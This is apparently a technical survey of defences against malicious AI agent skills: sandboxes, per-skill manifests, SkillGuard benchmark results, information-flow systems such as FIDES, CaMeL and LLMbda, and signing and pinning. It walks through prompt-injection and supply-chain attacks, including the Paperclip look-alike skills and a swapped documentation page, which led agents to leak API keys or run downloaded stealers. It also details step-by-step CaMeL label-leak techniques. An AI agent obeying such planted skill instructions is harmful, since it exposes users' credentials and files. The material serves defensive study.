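Some papers use "proof" in a different sense. In *PCM* (2026), an agent that asks another for a refund attaches cryptographic evidence, such as a record that a manager approved refunds on that order. The evidence shows that someone other than the agent recorded the approval, but it is not a mathematical derivation and doesn't show that the refund is a good idea. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes short certificates showing that an action satisfies an agreed rule. The recipient can check a certificate without repeating the agent's work and, in some versions, without seeing the private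 data it is based on.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) is closer to Necula's idea. It uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to state what must be true before each action (the precondition) and after it (the postcondition). For expense-report, the precondition might be that the reference is a receipt number, and the postcondition that only the report file has changed. The runtime checks the precondition, performs the action, checks the postcondition, and issues a certificate. It also checks that each action starts from the state the previous one ended in. The precondition would block the prose variant, since an API key isn't a receipt number. Checking the postcondition can't undo a request that has already left the machine.

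In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent works behind a gate called the Airlock, which lets each action through only if it comes with a valid proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. The agent can use any model, and a separate tool can produce the proof. The gate only has to check the proof, not work out for itself whether the action is allowed, so a contract can contain rules too complicated for an ordinary policy program to decide on the spot.

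With either scheme, someone has to think of the right rule. A contract that says only "contact the rates host and no other" would let the API key through. The script variant is also still hard, as it was for Doshi and colleagues' rules, because the theft happens inside a single call. A proof about that call would have to cover everything the script might do, which requires a sound version of Method A or a sandbox that limits the script while it runs.

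## Confining a skill while it runs

A sandbox can stop the theft in the script variant of expense-report even if nobody has noticed the lines added to the script. Scanners and proofs are meant to determine, before installation, whether a skill is malicious or could exceed its permissions. Confinement limits what the skill can do if it is malicious. If the script can contact only the rates host, it can't send the API key to the attacker's other host.

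Confining a skill while it runs is in one respect easier than analysing it beforehand. A static analyser can't tell which host a script will contact if the script reads the address from a settings file, but by the time the script tries to connect, the address is known and the sandbox can check it against a list. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the sandbox checks each action as it is attempted and doesn't have to predict what the script will do. The disadvantage is that some mistakes only show up during a run. If the author of an honest skill forgot to declare a backup rates host, the user finds out when the skill stops halfway through an expense claim.

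### Reference monitors and object capabilities

A reference monitor is a program that stands between other programs and the computer's resources and allows or denies each action. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson required that no action can bypass the monitor, that the programs it controls can't alter it, and that it is small enough for people to check thoroughly.

Ordinary programs are hard to confine because they have ambient authority, meaning they get their permissions from whoever started them. A script can open any file its user can open, just by naming it. In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described an alternative in which a program needs an unforgeable reference to a resource. This reference, now called an object capability, both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it. The expense script would start with references to the receipts folder, the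 rates host and the report file. It couldn't open the user's SSH keys, even if it knew where they were, because it would have no reference to them.

A program can pass its references on, but it can't pass on more than it has. Suppose the expense skill calls a second skill to lay out the report. Bhardwaj requires the second skill's declared level for each resource r to be no higher than the first's:

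D_child(r) ⊑ D_parent(r)

Permissions can only shrink or stay the same along a chain of such calls. The rule is strict because it compares whole manifests. If the layout skill also declares network access for an unrelated feature, a parent without network access can't call it at all. A more practical rule would allow the call with only the permissions that both manifests contain.

### SkillFortify's runtime theorem

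Bhardwaj also states a theorem about a sandbox for skills. It assumes that skills have no ambient authority, that they can't forge capabilities, and that the sandbox checks every action against the manifest. Let action a need level ℓ on resource r. The theorem is that every action the skill performs satisfies:

ℓ ⊑ D(r)

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. If the sandbox denies every action that exceeds the manifest, the actions it allows are within the manifest. Bhardwaj also claims in his proof sketch that a skill can never hold a capability it didn't declare. That doesn't follow, because his model lets one program give another access to a resource, so a skill could receive an undeclared capability from a second skill. The theorem still holds because the sandbox would block the skill from using that capability.

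The first version of SkillFortify specifies this sandbox but does not supply one. An implementation would have to check each shell command, every file the command reads and every host it contacts. Otherwise, the assumption that the sandbox checks every action would be false.

### Four places to put the checks

The host program, which runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, can check each call before executing it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* places its typed dispatcher at this layer and assumes that the runtime can intercept every tool call. A monitor here can check which tool the model is calling and with what arguments, but not what a script does after it starts.

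The host program can also start each script as a separate process and choose what to give it. This is the right place to control access to environment variables, because a process receives a copy of them when it starts and can read that copy without making a system call. A monitor that watches only system calls would not detect the read, so the host program has to leave the API key out of the copy.

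The operating system handles every request to open a file, start a program or make a connection, so it can enforce limits on compiled or disguised code that a scanner couldn't read. A firewall or proxy can also restrict which hosts the machine contacts.

| Layer | What the monitor can check | Script variant | Prose variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool and its arguments | Passes, because the call looks the same as the honest skill's | Passes unless a rule restricts the reference |
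| Process | What the script receives at the start | Fails if the host program withholds the key | Passes |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections | Fails when it contacts the undeclared host | Passes |
| Network | The destination of each connection | Fails when it contacts the undeclared host | Passes |

The two lower layers are harder for a script to evade, but they provide less information about why something happened. If the agent has loaded five skills and runs `curl`, the operating system identifies the process only as the agent's. To apply a different limit to each skill, the host program has to track which skill led to which process, but when the model has read all five, a process may not trace back to a single skill.

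### Permissions in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities a skill says it needs from the permissions the host program applies to each action. In one arrangement, skills run under a policy that belongs to the agent, user, workspace or profile, so every skill under that policy has the same permissions.

Claude Code mostly works this way, since the tool fields in a skill's manifest either don't restrict the agent or let the skill's author set the restrictions. Users can get closer to separate permissions for each skill with subagents, which are additional agents that Claude Code starts for part of a task. A subagent can load chosen skills at startup and has its own tool permissions, according to *Harnessing Agent Skills*. A user could run expense-report in a subagent that can run only one script. That would limit what the skill's prose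 could make the model do, but tool permissions alone wouldn't limit what the script does.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can start a skill from a menu or by typing its name. This lets the user control when the agent reads the skill, but it doesn't restrict the skill afterwards. Codex and Claude Code both let users attach their own checks to tool calls, which is how the SkillGuard system described below works.

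OpenClaw offered less protection when Bhardwaj surveyed it in early 2026, because its skills ran with the agent's full system privileges.

A container around the whole agent has the same limitation as a policy for the whole agent. The container in Anthropic's API has no network access, so it would stop both malicious variants of expense-report, but it would also stop the honest skill from fetching exchange rates.

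### SkillGuard and per-skill manifests

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, give each skill a manifest and enforce it at the tool-call layer. They use hooks, programs that the agent's software runs at fixed points such as just before a tool call. The checks work as follows:

1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in its manifest to a list for the session.
2. Before each tool call, it translates the call into a capability from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading a file or posting data to the web.
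3. It looks for a permission on the list that covers this capability and whose constraints fit. For example, a permission may apply only to files in the workspace.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the permission. If nothing on the list matches, it blocks the call.
5. If the call is a shell command, a small language-model agent also reads the command and any scripts it would run, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks those too.

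In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The backup script posted the user's document to the attacker's server. The small agent found that the script needed to post data to the web, which the manifest didn't declare, and SkillGuard blocked it.

The fifth step makes SkillGuard partly a scanner, because it predicts what a script will do and, if it approves, lets the script run without further limits. A script that hides its network request from the small agent would be allowed to run, whereas a firewall would still block the request.

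Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from SkillInject, a benchmark that adds malicious instructions to harmless skills. Each case had two versions, one in which the instruction blended in with the skill and one in which it was obvious. The table shows counts without SkillGuard, then with it. The last column comes from the runs with blended instructions.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Obvious attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Legitimate tasks completed |
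|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 (of 42) |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 (of 41) |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 (of 41) |

Across all three agents, SkillGuard cut the attack success rate from 36% to 19%, but also lowered the task completion rate from 87% to 81%. It used about 25% more tokens on average. Codex took nearly twice as long because it tended to look for another plan after a refusal, while Claude Code usually stopped and finished sooner.

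The tests probably overstate how well manifests work. Two members of the team wrote the manifests by studying the original, harmless skills, and the attack came afterwards. This resembles an attacker tampering with a harmless skill. An attacker who publishes a new skill also writes its manifest, and can declare every permission the attack needs. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the manifests contain 171 permissions at an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 different skills rather than 50.

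In another way, the tests were harsh, because the team approved every request that a manifest declared. A real user might have refused some, at least before tiring of the prompts.

Two other proposals address gaps in this design. A manifest covers everything a skill might do, but a user who only wants to check last month's totals doesn't need the expense skill to contact anyone. *SkillScope* (2026) describes this as a consent gap, in which the user asks for one task and the skill leads the agent into broader actions. It aims to enforce narrower permissions. SkillGuard's session list is also shared, so one skill may benefit from another's permissions. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), the skill loader by default allows a permission only if every skill loaded for the request declares it.

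### A permitted action with the wrong data

Many of the attacks that got past SkillGuard used permissions the skill legitimately had. One modified email skill instructed the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The manifest had to allow sending email, so this also permitted forwarding. In another case, the attacker instructed the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which needed only ordinary permissions to read and write files.

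The prose variant of expense-report works the same way, by putting the user's API key in a permitted request. Pan and colleagues suggest that manifests should list the domains a skill may contact. Such a list would help against many attacks, but not this one, since the rates host is the declared domain. It wouldn't help in their own email example either, if the forwarded messages go through the same email service as the legitimate ones.

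Rules that restrict the arguments of a tool call could help. Progent, a 2025 system that Pan and colleagues cite, puts a programmable policy layer between an agent and its tools and makes deterministic decisions about individual calls. Such a layer could enforce the receipt-number rule described earlier, but someone would have to write a similar rule for every argument of every skill. Tracking where the key goes is a more general approach.

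### Labels and noninterference

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data, and an integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced it. The user's API key might be labelled secret and trusted, while a page on the open web is labelled public and untrusted.

Anything the agent computes from labelled data inherits the labels. If a model reads a trusted request and an untrusted web page, its answer is untrusted, because the page may have influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. For the expense skill, the API key's label could list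 the user and the cloud provider that issued the key. A request containing the key could then go to the cloud provider but not to the rates host.

Strict labels block some things that users want. Declassification is a deliberate exception that lets secret data out. For example, the agent could send the date and currency of a private receipt to the rates host, which needs them. Endorsement is the equivalent exception for integrity, and lets the agent treat untrusted data as trusted.

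The ideal that labels are meant to achieve is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Let x and y be two inputs that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see, written x ≈ y. A program P satisfies noninterference for this observer if:

x ≈ y implies P(x) ≈ P(y)

Noninterference means that changing the hidden data never changes what the observer sees. Suppose the observer is the rates host, and the expense skill runs twice with the same receipts but different API keys. The honest skill sends the same requests both times, while the prose variant sends different ones if the agent complies. Noninterference therefore distinguishes the two skills, which capability containment couldn't do. Because a language model's output is partly random, the test has to compare the probabilities of each set of requests under the different keys.

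Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs of a program, but a monitor observes only one. The monitor may therefore miss information that leaks through an action the program didn't take, as happened in CaMeL.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that checks data labels before every tool call. Under its two basic policies, a consequential action must depend only on trusted data, and data may go only to people its label allows.

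These policies soon block nearly everything in a simple agent, because once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model sees only a name such as `#read_emails_0`, so it can send the emails on without reading them. To get information about their contents, it queries a second, isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a policy may allow that much influence from an untrusted source while blocking free text.

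FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into a forbidden tool call, but an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails one colleague when a confidential salary is high and another when it is low, the choice of recipient reveals whether the salary is high or low. Costa and colleagues accept this because, once the agent had used a tool that reads secrets, full noninterference would rule out most tool calls that outsiders can observe. The proof treats the language model as deterministic and excludes side channels such as timing.

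Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. FIDES stopped every attack when given suitable policies. With the policy checks off, its extra machinery reduced task success by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, because the variables let more tasks satisfy the policies. Neither comparison shows how many fewer tasks FIDES completes when its checks are switched on.

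### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. One model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, without seeing any untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks labels and applies the policies. An instruction hidden in an email can't change the program, because the first model finishes writing it before the second model reads the email.

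CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to those for FIDES. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two ways in which it leaks secrets. The first can reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold:

1. The program sets two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false.
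4. If `rich` is still true, it sends an email.

When the balance is high, CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret in step 2. The program then skips the assignment in step 3, so `rich` never receives a secret label, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, step 3 sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high by seeing if the email arrives.

The second leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. The outer loop doesn't track labels, so an attacker can repeat this until they have the whole secret.

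Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of the runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 71% and 37.5%. Garby and colleagues are a rival team, they tested only 16 distinct tasks, and the 95% margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way. But they also report a similar fall for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 after its developers switched them on.

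### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands designed LLMbda, a small programming language that labels every value and the conversation with the model. A program can start a separate conversation for untrusted data and return to the original one. If code that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. This prevents leaks like the one through `rich`, because the interpreter doesn't allow a secret to determine whether a public record changes.

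The main theorem is a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the program runs. Unlike the proof for FIDES, it allows for random model outputs. It has one exception, which concerns programs that don't finish. Suppose that two inputs differ only in secrets, and that the program fails to finish with probability d₁ on the first and d₂ on the second. Let Δ be half the sum of the differences in the probability of each visible result. Then:

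Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If the program always finishes, the two sets of probabilities are identical. If it fails to finish in 10% of runs on either input, Δ is at most 0.1. Runs that stop because of a policy violation count as unfinished.

A second theorem covers programs that endorse untrusted data. Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee, but it can't cause secrets to leak. Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, and the interpreter they verified is the same program that calls the language model. The theorems still depend on correct labels for all data sources and checks before every sensitive action. They also treat tools as part of the program, although real tools are outside it.

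To test the language, the team wrote an agent called RANDORI. It writes a plan and tries it out on invented data, so that error messages from failed attempts can't contain untrusted data. Then it runs the finished plan on real data. The plan may contain endorsements, but the model writes them before it sees any outside data.

| Banking runs completed without an attack | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
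| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| RANDORI, label checks on | 75% | 65% |
| RANDORI, label checks on, no endorsements | Not reported | 54% |

RANDORI performed about as well as CaMeL without its policies, given the wide margins of error. The team didn't test RANDORI with its own checks off, so these figures don't isolate the effect of enforcement. Removing endorsements lowered performance by 10 percentage points with MiMo-v2.5 and 12.5 with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

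Only two of 1,296 attacked runs ended in a successful attack. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed whatever the file contained. Labels account for only part of the near-perfect score. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan would never include, so writing the plan first was generally enough to defeat it.

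### When the attacker writes the instructions

The tests of FIDES, CaMeL and RANDORI all used AgentDojo, where the attacks arrive in data such as emails and files. None of the tests involved an installed skill. An agent reads SKILL.md as instructions, and all three designs rely on the planning model receiving trustworthy instructions. Costa and colleagues, for example, assume that system messages and tool descriptions can be trusted, and a skill's text would most naturally fall into the same category.

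If the host program labels SKILL.md as trusted, the prose variant's sentence about the API key counts as a trusted instruction, and an integrity policy won't block the resulting request. A confidentiality policy could still block it, because that policy depends on where the key is going, regardless of who suggested sending it.

This works only if the key is labelled secret. FIDES treats the user's messages as public by default, so a key typed into the chat would have no protection. Marking the whole message as secret would be too strict, because everything the model wrote afterwards would be secret too, including a legitimate request for the euro rate. The host program could instead store the key in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The secret label would then apply only to calls that use the key.

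If SKILL.md is instead labelled untrusted, the agent can't take any consequential action after reading it, so harmless skills stop working too. An isolated model could read the file safely, but it has no tools, and a skill is useful only if its instructions lead to action. The remaining option is for someone to review and endorse the text, but then the protection depends on the reviewer.

Scripts need separate treatment because FIDES needs accurate information about which data a tool may read and change to label its results correctly, and in a malicious skill the attacker supplies the tool. An operating-system sandbox can provide that information by enforcing limits on what the script can access. If it restricts the script to the receipts folder, the report file and the rates host, the script variant can't send the key to the undeclared host. The host program can also treat the rates provider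 as a possible reader of everything passed to the script. It would then withhold an API key whose label doesn't include that provider, which would stop the prose variant.

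## Signatures, pinned versions and trust scores

A reviewer's approval of a skill covers only the files the reviewer read. Anyone who relies on it needs to know that the files on their machine are the same ones and came from the publisher named on the listing. Hashes, signatures, build provenance and lockfiles can establish this, but they don't show that the publisher is honest.

### What each record proves

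A user can compute the hash of a downloaded skill and compare it with the hash of the approved version. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical. The user has to get the approved hash from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a skill on a website can usually replace the hash listed next to it.

To sign a skill digitally, the publisher signs a hash of the skill's files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly these files. NVIDIA signs the skills in its own catalogue this way, though it describes the signing as an experiment.

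NVIDIA's published verification command includes an option to ignore files that the signature doesn't cover. This could matter for the expense-report skill, because Python looks for imported modules in the script's own folder first. If the script imports `requests`, someone could add a malicious `requests.py` to that folder after NVIDIA signed the skill. The script would load the added file, and the check would still pass. Without the option, the check should fail, but it would also fail if the added file were harmless.

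Build provenance is a record of which source code and build system produced a file. Sigstore lets publishers sign software by logging in to an existing online account instead of managing a long-lived key. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a publisher documents and protects the build. Bhardwaj left signing out of SkillFortify but proposes a protocol modelled on Sigstore for skill registries. Most skills are text files that nobody compiles, so their provenance is usually just a repository and a commit (a saved state of the repository's files).

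A lockfile lists the skills in a project so that everyone working on it can install the same files. The skills.sh command-line tool writes a lockfile that records each skill's source and hash. Mintlify explains that teams are meant to store the file with their code. In the compatible tool agentskills-cli, the hash covers the path and contents of every file in the skill's folder.

The author of the malicious script variant of expense-report can satisfy all four checks:

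| Record | What it proves | What the malicious author does |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The files haven't changed since someone computed it | Publishes the hash of the malicious files |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved the files | Signs them with their own key |
| Build provenance | The files came from a particular source | Puts the added lines in the public source |
| Lockfile | A team has the same files | Nothing, because the team's own tool records the malicious version |

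### The look-alike skills on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign from the summer of 2026 that relied on changing skills after people had begun to install them. On 2 July, an attacker copied the source code of the AI tool Paperclip into a GitHub account with a similar name. Paperclip comes with a set of skills, and by 5 July identical copies of them were on skills.sh, the marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel.

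On 11 July the attacker added the same malicious setup document to seven folders. It contained instructions for the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program searched 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and the agent was supposed to open the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

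The skills were among the most popular on skills.sh throughout July. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then, their install counters totalled more than 1.7 million.

That figure isn't the number of victims, for several reasons:

- Vercel counts installs, not people, so the same person can appear more than once.
- The total combines the counters of several related skills. Individual counters were close to 300,000, so if everyone installed six skills together, 1.7 million installs would represent about 283,000 installations of the set.
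- Some installs took place before 11 July, when the skills were still clean.
- Installing a malicious version didn't steal anything until an agent followed the setup document or ran the altered software.

The counters may also have been inflated. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

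The attacker also published two Python packages on PyPI. One, paperclip-ai, had harmless public source code, but its publishing workflow downloaded a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and sent that to PyPI. The workflow logged in through OpenID Connect, which can prove which repository's workflow is publishing a package. The login was genuine, but the package contained a credential stealer that wasn't in the source. Someone could have found the mismatch by rebuilding the package from the source and comparing the two. In practice, researchers found each package within two hours, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks.

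### What pinning would have stopped

Pinning a skill means fixing it to one version, so that a routine update can't replace it. A user who pinned a Paperclip skill before 11 July would have kept the clean setup document, whereas a user without a pin might have accepted the malicious one as an ordinary update. According to Mintlify, the update check for skills.sh compares hashes and reports any difference as an available update, so it reports an attack the same way as a bug fix.

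A user who first installed the skill after 11 July would have pinned the malicious version, and the pin would have kept it in place even after Vercel removed the listing. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that people have to delete installed copies by hand.

Pinning only the skill's folder would also have left users exposed to changes elsewhere in the attacker's repository. The attacker had added malicious code to the Paperclip server on 6 July, five days before altering the skills. Anyone who ran that server could have lost their credentials even if their skill folder was clean.

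The strength of a pin depends on what it refers to. The `gh skill` command, which GitHub (2026) introduced in April, can pin a skill to a commit or a tag. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, so changing the contents changes the identifier. A tag is a name, such as v1.2.0, that the publisher can usually move to another commit. Astro's skill installer, rosie, flags a moved tag as a serious finding but still completes the update, because the publisher may have moved the tag to fix a security problem.

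Publishers on GitHub can make a release immutable to prevent later changes to it, but this is optional. GitHub says that users who pin a tag to an immutable release are "fully protected" if someone takes over the repository, but this doesn't protect them if the release was malicious to begin with.

`gh skill` also writes the skill's repository, version and hash into SKILL.md, so they stay with the file when people copy it. This record isn't a signature, so someone could alter the instructions, leave the record unchanged and pass the file off as the original.

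### When the hash stays the same but the instructions change

A hash covers the files in a skill, not the web pages they link to. In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated this with brand-landingpage, a skill that supposedly used Google's design tool Stitch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examined the skill's text and found no malicious code. The skill told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as the "ground truth", install any missing software, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. These instructions are reasonable for a new tool, but the documentation link led to a domain that AIR controlled.

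The Hacker News (2026) reported that the link first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have stolen files. The skill itself didn't change, so its hash would still have matched and any signature would still have been valid.

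Gen Agent Trust Hub passed the skill in *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit published on skills.sh in April, and described AIR's domain as the vendor's own. It passed a second listing in May. AIR, which was about to launch its own skill marketplace, claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed this.

An author could avoid this risk by including a copy of the documentation in the skill, where the hash would cover it. This doesn't suit skills that need current information. For example, Tessl publishes a Snyk warning that a skill for the Apache Airflow project reads proposals and code changes from the web while it runs. The warning is correct, since those pages can influence the agent, but the skill is meant to read them. The agent would have to treat them as untrusted data.

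### Choosing a safe set of versions

Skills can depend on other skills, so a user may need to pin the versions of several at once. SkillFortify chooses these versions with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

Suppose expense-report has one version, E1, and needs two other skills. One fetches exchange rates and has versions F1 and F2. The other lays out the report and has versions L1 and L2. L2 conflicts with F1, and F2 needs shell access, which the user doesn't allow. Each version's name stands for the statement "install this version", ¬ means "not", and ∨ means "or".

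| Rule | Statements |
|---|---|
| Install what the user requested | E1 |
| Install at most one version of each skill | ¬F1 ∨ ¬F2; ¬L1 ∨ ¬L2 |
| Satisfy dependencies | ¬E1 ∨ F1 ∨ F2; ¬E1 ∨ L1 ∨ L2 |
| Avoid conflicts | ¬L2 ∨ ¬F1 |
| Ban versions that exceed the allowed capabilities | ¬F2 |

The solver has to install E1, which needs a version of the rates skill. F2 is banned, which leaves F1. F1 rules out L2, so the only solution is E1, F1 and L1. An installer that ignored capabilities and preferred the newest versions would have chosen F2 and L2.

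SkillFortify writes the solution to a lockfile with a hash for each skill. In Bhardwaj's tests on generated collections of 1,000 skills, the median solving time was 27 milliseconds.

His resolution theorem states that the solver finds a solution if and only if a secure installation exists, and that every solution is secure. An installation is secure if all dependencies are present, no installed skills conflict, and no skill needs a capability outside the allowed set. The second part follows directly from the rules in the table.

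The first part of the theorem needs a small correction because Bhardwaj's definition of a secure installation doesn't require it to contain the skills the user asked for, so an empty installation always qualifies. If the publisher withdrew L1, the solver would correctly report that it couldn't install expense-report, but the empty installation would still count as secure. The theorem would be fixed if the definition required the installation to contain the requested skills and at most one version of each.

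If the capability labels are right, the repaired theorem guarantees that the solver never selects a skill that needs capabilities the user doesn't allow. But SkillFortify's pattern matching can miss capabilities, and the solver cannot detect a wrong label. For example, the solver could install F2 if its labels left out shell access.

The allowed set also applies to the whole installation. The user has to allow network access for the rates skill, so a version of the layout skill that needs network access would also be acceptable, even though a layout skill has no reason to use the network.

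### SkillFortify's trust score

Several versions may satisfy the rules, and Bhardwaj proposes a trust score to help users and installers choose between them. It combines four signals, each from 0 to 1: provenance (P), the results of static analysis (B), popularity and reviews in the community (C), and the skill's security history (H). With the default weights, the score is:

T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

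SkillFortify multiplies a skill's trust score by the lowest score among its dependencies. A skill with a score of 0.85 and a dependency with a score of 0.6 therefore gets 0.51.

The score also falls while a skill goes without updates. After t days, it is:

T(t) = T₀ × e^(−0.01t)

A score of 0.85 falls to about 0.35 after 90 days and 0.14 after 180. This decay is meant to reduce trust in abandoned software, which may contain unpatched vulnerabilities. But a small skill that works well and needs no changes loses trust at the same rate.

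Bhardwaj's monotonicity theorem states that positive evidence never lowers a skill's trust score. None of the weights is negative, so raising a signal can't reduce the total. He argues that this gives authors a reason to sign their skills and fix vulnerabilities, since they will never lose trust by doing so.

But the theorem counts any increase in a signal as positive evidence, whatever caused it. The table follows a malicious skill that the static analysis misses, assuming a new skill's empty security record counts as clean.

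| Stage | P | B | C | H | Score | Bhardwaj's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, unsigned and without users | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Community verified |
| The attacker generates fake installs and reviews | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | Community verified |
| The attacker also signs the skill | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | Formally verified |

The labels are misleading because they depend only on the total. The skill is "community verified" before it has any users, and signing it makes it "formally verified" without any new analysis.

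An attacker doesn't need fake accounts. AIR got its skill into a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars, and the skill appeared to share the repository's popularity. A scoring system could treat a sudden rise in installs as suspicious, but then more installs would sometimes lower the score, and the theorem would no longer hold for installs.

Attackers can also exploit updates, because SkillFortify recalculates the signals and restarts the decay whenever an author updates a skill. If the analysis had missed the malicious setup document in the Paperclip skills, the update that added it would have counted as good maintenance.

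These are weaknesses in the model more than in the released tool, which Bhardwaj says calculates trust from information on the user's machine. Adding signals such as download counts and reviews will require better data from registries.

### What registries offered in 2026

Registries and catalogues differ in what they let users verify and how they review skills after publication. By late 2026, their documentation and announcements described these measures:

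| Source of skills | Checking or fixing a version | Review |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Users can install a numbered version | Daily rescans |
| skills.sh | The installer records a hash in a lockfile | Public audits by three security companies |
| GitHub's `gh skill` | Users can pin a tag or commit, and publishers can make releases immutable | Left to the user |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | NVIDIA signs each skill | Scan before publication |
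| Chainguard's catalogue | Chainguard publishes a record of its changes | New review when the original skill changes |

ClawHub didn't require authors to sign skills when Bhardwaj surveyed it early in the year. For plugins, which are a separate kind of package, OpenClaw can compare the downloaded file with a hash from the registry. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says skills.sh hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard, but the Paperclip copies stayed on the trending list after they became malicious. GitHub warns that it doesn't verify skills installed with *gh skill install*. Unless the user chooses a version, the command installs the latest tagged release, or the newest files if there isn't one.

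Chainguard (2026), a software security company, copies skills from public registries, removes risky features and repeats the process whenever the original changes. It should therefore have a chance to catch an update like the one on 11 July. It might miss a change to a linked page, because the original skill stays the same. ClawHub's daily rescans have the same gap unless the scanner also follows the links.

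*How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) advises companies to keep approved skills in their own repository, review every change, and install from a fixed version instead of "latest". This would stop an outside publisher from changing a skill without the company's knowledge. The company would still have to review each version properly, including the pages it links to, and monitor those pages for changes.

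## What a hard guarantee would require

A user who wants a firm promise about expense-report needs a statement precise enough to turn out false. One possible version is this:

> This guarantee covers the model, the skill's scripts and any programs they start, in a session that loads no other skill (the covered behaviour). None of these will open any of the user's files except the receipts and the report, change any except the report, contact any host except the rates host, or let a request's contents depend on anything except the dates, currencies and numbers of the receipts (the property). The guarantee holds whatever the skill's author and the rates provider (the attacker) write or send, provided that the agent's runtime, the operating system, the hardware and the person who approved the manifest are reliable (the trusted base).

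The promise has to hold even if hidden instructions completely mislead the language model, so the model isn't in the trusted base. Each part also excludes something:

| Part | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who already controls the user's machine |
| Covered behaviour | Sessions with a second skill, and anything the user does by hand |
| Property | Whether the report is correct, and what the provider can infer from the number and timing of requests |
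| Trusted base | Bugs in the listed software, and bad judgement by the approver |

The second exclusion matters in practice. This guarantee would not have protected anyone who pasted the ClawHavoc command into a terminal.

### Five conditions

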